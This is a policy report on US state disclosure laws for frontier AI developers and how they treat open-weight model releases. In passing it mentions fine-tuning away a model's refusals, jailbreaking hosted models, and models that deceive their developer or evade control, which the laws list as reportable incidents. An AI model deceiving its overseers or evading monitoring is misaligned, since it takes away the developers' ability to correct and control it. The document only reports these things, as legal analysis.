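# Transparency rules for frontier AI developers in the United States and the release of open-weight models

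## What transparency rules and open-weight release mean

Transparency rules for frontier AI require the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage severe risks, report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. In the United States these rules come from the states, and California's governor signed the first of them in September 2025. They let the developer decide whether and how to release a model. Other rules restrict that choice by forbidding a release, delaying it or attaching conditions to it.

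The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, but once people have downloaded the model itself, the company can no longer recall or effectively control it. American lawmakers, developers and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some think disclosure is enough, some want the law to protect open models, and some want a public body with the power to stop a release.

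### Weights, compute and degrees of openness

A large AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. The October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The trained weights are saved in a file. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's architecture can run the model without the training data or the machines that produced it. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. A model of that size can be copied onto one ordinary hard drive, although running it takes a server full of specialised processors.

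Producing the weights is the expensive part, and American laws measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training run consumes. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this from the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in most of these laws. A model above the threshold is a frontier model, and anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a frontier developer. The 2023 order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. If a cluster of that size could run at its theoretical maximum throughout, which no cluster does, it would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

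Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, calls compute thresholds imperfect but necessary and advises policymakers to keep a way of changing the metric as well as the number.

Developers choose how much of a model to release. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers. With an open-weight model, the public can download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. An open-source model comes with a licence, and usually with code and information about the data, that let others study, change and share it. Definitions of "open source" differ between laws, and companies use the term loosely.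 *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that many releases labelled "open-source" leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. The report argues that the weights are what matter for risk, because access to them allows someone to repurpose a model. The distinction still matters legally, since a statute that favours "open-source" models may not cover one that is only open-weight.

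### What a developer gives up on release

The company behind a closed model has several controls that are separate from the weights. It can log requests to look for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, and run filters, usually smaller models that screen users' questions and the model's answers. It can also replace a flawed version overnight for every user, or shut off the service in an emergency. These controls run on the company's own servers and are not included when someone downloads a model's weights.

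The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests does carry over to an open release, since it is part of the weights, but it gives little protection against a determined user. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can change a model's behaviour with what Özcan and colleagues describe as minimal cost and effort. Well-meaning users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often miss the damage. The developer's licence terms still apply after release, but users can ignore them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes.

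The developer also can't take back the model weights once it has released them. Every copy is identical to the original, anyone who has one can repost it, and the developer has no full list of these people and no way to reach their machines. It can delete its own page and publish a safer version, but people who prefer the unsafe version will keep it.

Developers can't perfectly control closed models either. Users can jailbreak hosted models, bypassing their safeguards, and if someone steals the weights, whoever receives them can use the model as if it were open-weight. The risk of theft is one reason nearly all the frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and industry rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, require developers to secure their weights. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models,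 but argued against taking comfort from this. The absence of such misuse is some evidence, but only about the models available at that time.

### Four kinds of rule

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information. The main documents under the state laws are a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a transparency report, which is due when the developer deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model. According to CSIS, the American bills set the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. The laws require the developer to write and publish a framework, but the developer chooses most of its content, and the laws don't prescribe an acceptable level of risk.

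In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework passes. People often discuss audits together with third-party evaluations, but an auditor examines a company's records and practices, while an evaluator tests the model. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used a third party, while Illinois requires them to use one.

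Testing before release means that someone, such as the developer, a contractor or a government laboratory, measures what a model can do before the public gets it. A rule that requires only testing leaves the release decision with the developer. The federal version is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) provides for developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

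A release restriction forbids, delays or sets conditions on making a model available. Licensing is a standing restriction, but a single order can also restrict release. On June 12, 2026, ten days after signing the order with that disclaimer, the administration applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for people who are not US citizens. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says it forced both models out of public access altogether. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center, a liberal think tank, considers these events de facto licensing. That label is open to doubt, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product may feel less free to refuse a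 "voluntary" test.

### One model, released twice

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield trains the 1.2 × 10^26-operation model from the calculation above. Larkfield earns enough to count as a large frontier developer, a category that carries extra duties. It offers the model as a hosted service in March and posts the same weights for download in September. Larkfield knows that the model is good at finding exploitable flaws in software without the filter that blocks most requests to find them on the hosted service.

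In March, all four rules can be applied. The disclosure duty requires Larkfield to publish its framework and, at launch, a transparency report covering the risks it assessed and its reliance on the filter. If a serious incident follows, Larkfield must tell the authorities, and it has the logs to work out what happened. An auditor can ask whether the filter ran on all traffic and whether anyone reviewed the accounts it flagged. Under a testing rule, evaluators receive the model before launch and can examine it as customers will use it, with the filter on. A regulator with power over release could approve the launch on condition that the filter stays on, and could still order Larkfield to shut down the service in April.

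The September release of the weights is a harder case. A disclosure duty that applies to "new or substantially changed" models might, depending on its drafting, require no new report, because the weights have not changed. The March report would then describe a filter that downloaders don't have. A better-drafted duty would require a new report when the form of release changes, and Larkfield would have to say what it expects people to do with an unfiltered model. Larkfield would still have to report incidents, but it would probably learn of them from victims or the press. The auditor can confirm that Larkfield carried out whatever assessment it promised in its framework before publishing weights, but cannot audit what happens on other people's computers, because Larkfield has no records of it.

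Open-weight release changes testing most. Evaluators now have to examine the weights without the filter, and after someone has fine-tuned them to try to remove the refusals, because the public will be able to do the same. The 2023 order's definition of a dangerous model already covered models with safeguards for end users as well as those without. Timing matters too, because test results can inform Larkfield's choice in August, but by October they can only inform everyone else's precautions. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models follows similar logic. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release and steers developers towards safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

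A power to restrict release would let the regulator stop the September upload or allow it only after further safeguards. If the regulator waited until October, its order would bind Larkfield and the American sites that host the file, but it would not affect copies on private disks or servers abroad.

### From a federal reporting duty to state law

The first American reporting duty on developers of such models was federal, and it required them to report to the government rather than to the public. Section 4.2 of the October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report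 on an ongoing basis on their training activities and plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

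The reports went to officials, but section 4.2 gave them no power to stop a release. For open weights, section 4.6 called for a study, with a public consultation on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, according to NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

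The states took over. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked for expert advice. The resulting report, published by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025, took "trust but verify" as its motto and treated publication, third-party assessment and adverse-event reporting as separate tools that work together. California's law followed that September and New York's in December, and Illinois approved its own in 2026. These laws base their compute thresholds on the 2023 order, but developers now have to publish much of what they once had to tell officials in confidence.

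The federal government has tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws, but has not passed a law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts. In December 2025 an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to identify objectionable state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

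At the beginning of December 2026, three states have frontier disclosure laws and Congress has enacted none. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that states are still moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill, was still under revision according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The standing federal measures are voluntary. On September 29 the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary commitments on model controls and audits. Companies have had the testing scheme under the June order since August, but the government had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Press accounts,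 including Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, agree that the scheme leaves out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the Chinese state agency's summary of American reporting, specifies that the exemption is for American open-weight models and adds that they could come under review later if their capabilities jump.

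## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

The three state laws share most of their wording. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both take effect on January 1, 2027. Law firms differ on how well the three fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. The second description fits the definitions better, since whole paragraphs match almost word for word. A developer that complies with California's law already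 does most of what the other two require.

### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, applies the threshold of 10^26 operations to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

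A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a big technology group therefore counts as large. Investment isn't revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sold very little doesn't count as large.

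The definition of a frontier developer matters to people who build on someone else's open weights. Suppose a medical software company downloads the model from Larkfield, the fictional developer introduced earlier, and fine-tunes it for a few hours. The result is probably still a frontier model, because the computing power counted toward the threshold includes Larkfield's original training run. But under California's law, the software company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and a few hours of fine-tuning uses far less. New York's law has the same phrase. Illinois's law omits it and refers to a person who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the specification. That wording is less clear, but a court would probably read it the same way, since otherwise every hobbyist who adapts a large open model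 would be a frontier developer.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The developer's activities must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of the following in it:

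- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

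The definition would cover an attack on a power grid that Larkfield's model carried out on its own and that did more than a billion dollars in damage. It probably wouldn't cover the same attack if a criminal gang directed the model step by step, because the clause on cyberattacks requires an absence of meaningful human oversight and the clause on expert help covers only weapons. The definition therefore largely excludes deliberate misuse of models for hacking, which is one of the things a hosted model's filters are meant to prevent.

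### The framework and the transparency report

Only large frontier developers have to write a frontier AI framework. They must publish it on their websites, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds at which it considers that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies, and how it uses third parties to check them;
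- risks from its own internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- its internal governance and its use of national and international standards.

"Approaches" is a loose word. On third parties, for instance, a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it uses none.

The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use one extensively inside the company. This is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating the release decision. The law requires the developer to have a review process and follow it, but doesn't set a result that the process must reach before a release can go ahead.

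The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken a commitment, but until it does, breaking the commitment violates state law. This was not true of the voluntary frameworks that the major developers had published before.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must state in its transparency report the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which for an open-weight model would presumably include the licence terms. The report must also give the developer's web address and a way to contact it, but this basic version doesn't have to cover risk.

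Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did under the framework for that model. They can put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document developers commonly issue at launch. The law requires only summaries, so outsiders may not get enough detail to repeat the tests.

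Developers must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. No official has to approve it and there is no waiting period, so Larkfield could post its report and its weights at the same time.

### Reports that go to the state

SB 53 also covers two kinds of information that the public doesn't see directly. The first is about catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the office about in writing. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and some risks, such as the model evading oversight, can arise during that time.

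The second stream, reports of critical safety incidents, applies to all frontier developers. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If thieves copied Larkfield's weights from its servers and nobody was hurt, the theft on its own would not be a critical safety incident.

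A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, but Larkfield has no logs from downloaded copies of its model, and SB 53 doesn't require it to look for incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, which might help a little, although the victim of an attack often won't know which model the attacker used.

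Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's.

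### Redactions, false statements, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not set up a routine official review to compare the published and full versions.

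No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A reassuring summary of alarming test results therefore breaks the law even if it covers every required item. The rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

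The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. An engineer with other duties who happens to discover a problem isn't a covered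 employee, but California's general whistleblower law still applies.

These employment rules refer to foundation models, while the publication rules refer to frontier models. A frontier developer's safety staff can therefore also report dangers from the company's smaller models, including an open-weight model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a failure that lasts for months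 is uncertain.

Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The act also does not give the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a release.

### The deployment ban that New York passed and repealed

New York ended up with a similar law, but an earlier version forbade some deployments. Both houses passed that version of the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). It barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the bill. Critical harm began at the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to National Law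 Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences from California's bill.

Under an earlier version of the bill, which the New York State Senate published on June 3, a developer counted as deploying a model if it used the model itself or made it "foreseeably available" to others for use, modification or copying. Before deploying a model, the developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and its testing procedure had to assess whether modifying the model could increase the risk. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction. The legislature amended the bill once more before passing it, but kept the ban.

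This would have been a demanding rule for open weights. Before the September upload, Larkfield would have had to judge whether the risk of releasing the model without its filter was reasonable. The June 3 print did not define "unreasonable". It also had no licensing step, so Larkfield would have made the judgement itself, and the Attorney General could have challenged it. An injunction would have been useful only if the Attorney General had learned of the plan before the upload.

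The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make in a second bill. She signed that bill on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one, which does not ban deployments that create an unreasonable risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes much of the new text as drawn from California's law.

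New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployments seems to have been in effect, on paper, for about a week. The original act was due to start on March 19, 2026, the 90th day after it became law. The amendment moved that date to January 1, 2027, but the governor signed it eight days too late to stop the original from starting. The state's consolidated statutes, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), now list only the sections of the new article.

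The rewrite removed other provisions that would have affected open models, including one on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Under the bill as passed, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million, as National Law Review reported. The final law defines frontier models only by the number of operations used in training. A developer can therefore keep its largest model closed and release the weights of a distilled version without a transparency report for that version, if the smaller model's own training uses no more than 10^26 operations.

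The rewrite also widened the causal test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that earlier language would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. The final law requires only a material contribution, as California's does. This matters for open-weight models because any harm usually comes through other people's actions. The law still lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

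### What New York's law adds to California's

New York's amended RAISE Act keeps California's thresholds, definitions and two-part transparency report. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, which leaves less room for vague statements than California's word "approaches". Developers report to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

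New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. If Larkfield learned on the morning of October 1, 2027 that its model had escaped its control and killed someone, it would have to report this to New York by the morning of October 4 and to California by October 16. Large developers also need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

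Under New York's amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but the text of the amendment includes the $3 million cap for later violations.

New York also requires registration. Under section 1428, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. This is technically a condition on release, which goes beyond a disclosure duty, but it is mild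 in practice because the statement doesn't cover how dangerous a model is. The section gives the office no express power to refuse a statement on safety grounds, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. California's act has no equivalent clause. The word "operating" could bring many open-weight models under the law, since anyone in New York who runs a downloaded copy is arguably operating the model there, even if its developer has no office in the state. The law exempts Empire AI, a consortium defined in another state law, and accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

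Unlike California's law, New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although the June 3 print had one. The act does give the new office general authority to make rules, and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. Developers' duties in New York could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions.

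### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi and colleagues, or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines California's structure with New York's 72-hour deadline and two-step penalties, and adds an annual audit.

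Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require precautions, such as having the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and not copy it.

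The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the act's section on the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the required audit doesn't cover it.

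Illinois's duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Transparency reports begin in 2027, and large developers' reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't yet require. This gap should matter little to companies that already have a framework under California's law. Illinois calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, which would make developers easier to compare.

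Developers register in Illinois as they do in New York, except that they renew every year. They report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The whistleblower section resembles California's, but SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, whatever their job, who discloses a violation in good faith. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with an equivalent federal regime that the agency has designated, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

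### How the three laws treat open weights

None of the laws has a chapter on open models, so their treatment of weights depends on a few phrases, the first of which is the definition of "deploy". In all three states, a developer deploys a model when it gives outsiders access "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both hosted services, which make a model available for use, and downloadable weights, which people can copy and modify. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report when it posts weights for download.

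Larkfield's case is harder because it released the same model twice. The report is due when a developer deploys a "new" or "substantially modified" frontier model, and in September the model is neither. On the plain wording, Larkfield owes no second report when it moves from a hosted service to open weights. Larkfield's framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and Larkfield could choose to count a change in the form of release. One could also plausibly argue that the March report, which describes the filter, would become misleading if Larkfield left it online once the weights were public. But the ban on misleading statements wasn't written with this situation in mind, and Larkfield could answer that the report was accurate for the hosted service.

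All three states' definitions of deployment exclude access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can send weights to an outside tester without triggering a report. Illinois also excludes access given primarily for "researching" the model. A company that posted weights under a research-only licence might therefore claim that it hadn't deployed the model, although the claim would be weak if anyone could download the file.

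All three states require the framework to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. Larkfield's weights are unreleased from March to September, even though customers are using the model, so the framework must cover them. The duty stops applying to those weights once Larkfield uploads them. The word "unreleased" shows that the drafters expected some developers to publish weights, and it spares those developers from having to secure files they have already made public.

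None of the three states' laws exempts open models. California's act mentions the "open-source community" once, as one of the groups whose views the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions. New York's university exemption depends on who is doing the work, so it would cover a university's closed model as well as an open one. An open-weight developer above the thresholds has the same publication duties as a closed one, and may publish the weights once it has met those duties.

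| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Nearly the same wording |
| **Large frontier developer** | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
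| **Framework** | Large developers; yearly review, material changes published within 30 days | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| **Transparency report** | At or before deployment; risk summaries from large developers only | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| **Internal-use risk summaries** | Large developers; every three months or on their own reasonable schedule | Every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
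| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| **Registration** | None | Large developers; every two years | Large developers; every year |
| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | None | Yes |
| **Maximum civil penalty (large developers only)** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
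| **Does posting weights count as deployment?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the primary purpose is research on the model |
| **Weights under the security duty** | Unreleased only | Unreleased only | Unreleased only |
| **Exemption for open models** | None | None; separate exemption for academic research | None |

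## The case for disclosure that leaves release free

The state laws require developers to publish information but do not restrict the release of models. Their defenders argue that outsiders know too little about frontier models to regulate them well, and that developers can supply much of the missing information at little expense. Once a developer has published its safety commitments, a state can also enforce them without judging how dangerous each model is.

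### Who makes the case

California first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. About two weeks later, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported it, published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

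They still disagreed about SB 1047, but both were deeply uncertain about how far and how fast AI would advance. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model in development first reached a major new capability, and to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They also wanted legal protection for employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law. Finally, companies would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. These "would not be subject to regulatory approval", but scientists and the public would read them and point out flaws.

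The California Report of June 2025 supplies most of the evidence for disclosure, but in it Bommasani and colleagues take no side on any bill and don't argue that release should be unrestricted. They compare the benefits of open weights for innovation, competition, privacy and science with the greater risk of misuse, and leave policymakers to decide how to balance them.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) that SB 53 would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, promoted it as a "trust-but-verify" approach. Supporters of disclosure don't all want the same thing, since Ball preferred it to stricter rules and Wiener had already tried and failed to pass them.

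### The argument

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how developers reduce them. Ball and Kokotajlo worried that a misinformed public might end up with harmful laws, or with none when it needed them. They also worried that a company could build a world-changing system with only its own staff and a few senior officials aware of it.

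Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of other industries. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Tobacco companies similarly hid what they knew about smoking. The report doesn't accuse AI developers of the same motives. Both industries published plenty of misleading material, so these examples support not only disclosure but also the report's conclusion that someone independent must check what companies publish.

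Disclosure should be a fairly small burden on developers, since they already produce much of the information for their own use. A company can publish facts that its competitors already know without losing an advantage, and can give more sensitive material to the government in confidence. A developer that has had no incidents has very little to report. Transparency and secrecy do conflict, but Bommasani and colleagues think the industry's disclosure practices are so immature that companies can disclose much more before they run into those conflicts.

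The light burden of disclosure matters because lawmakers don't know how serious the risks are. If they impose strict rules early, the rules may turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late. In the meantime, they can require disclosure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* makes this argument, saying that published frameworks and model reports could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. The argument is weaker for open weights, since a rule passed after a dangerous model is released can't recall it.

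Disclosure rules are also simpler to enforce. To enforce a ban on unreasonably risky releases, a state has to prove that a model is too dangerous, which experts may dispute. Under SB 53, it only has to show that a developer didn't follow its own framework. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that outside testers will try to remove the model's refusals before it posts the weights, then posts them without the test. The Attorney General can prove the violation from the framework and the company's records, without having to establish what the model might do.

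Disclosure rules also help whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. Under SB 53, an employee who reports such a breach by a large developer is reporting a violation of state law.

Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would make formal requirements of what it and many other frontier companies already did. It argued that without the law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If this is right, SB 53 places little extra burden on responsible companies, but its main benefit is to keep them from cutting back those programmes.

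### What California gave up

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener has called it a liability bill, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
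|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut down training and every copy it controls | No duty |
| **Versions modified by others** | Developer must take reasonable care that they pose no unreasonable risk | No duty |
| **Release** | Banned if the model or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes its report |
| **Safety document** | Specific enough for a third party to check compliance; Attorney General can see the full text | Describes the developer's approach; no routine official review of the full text |
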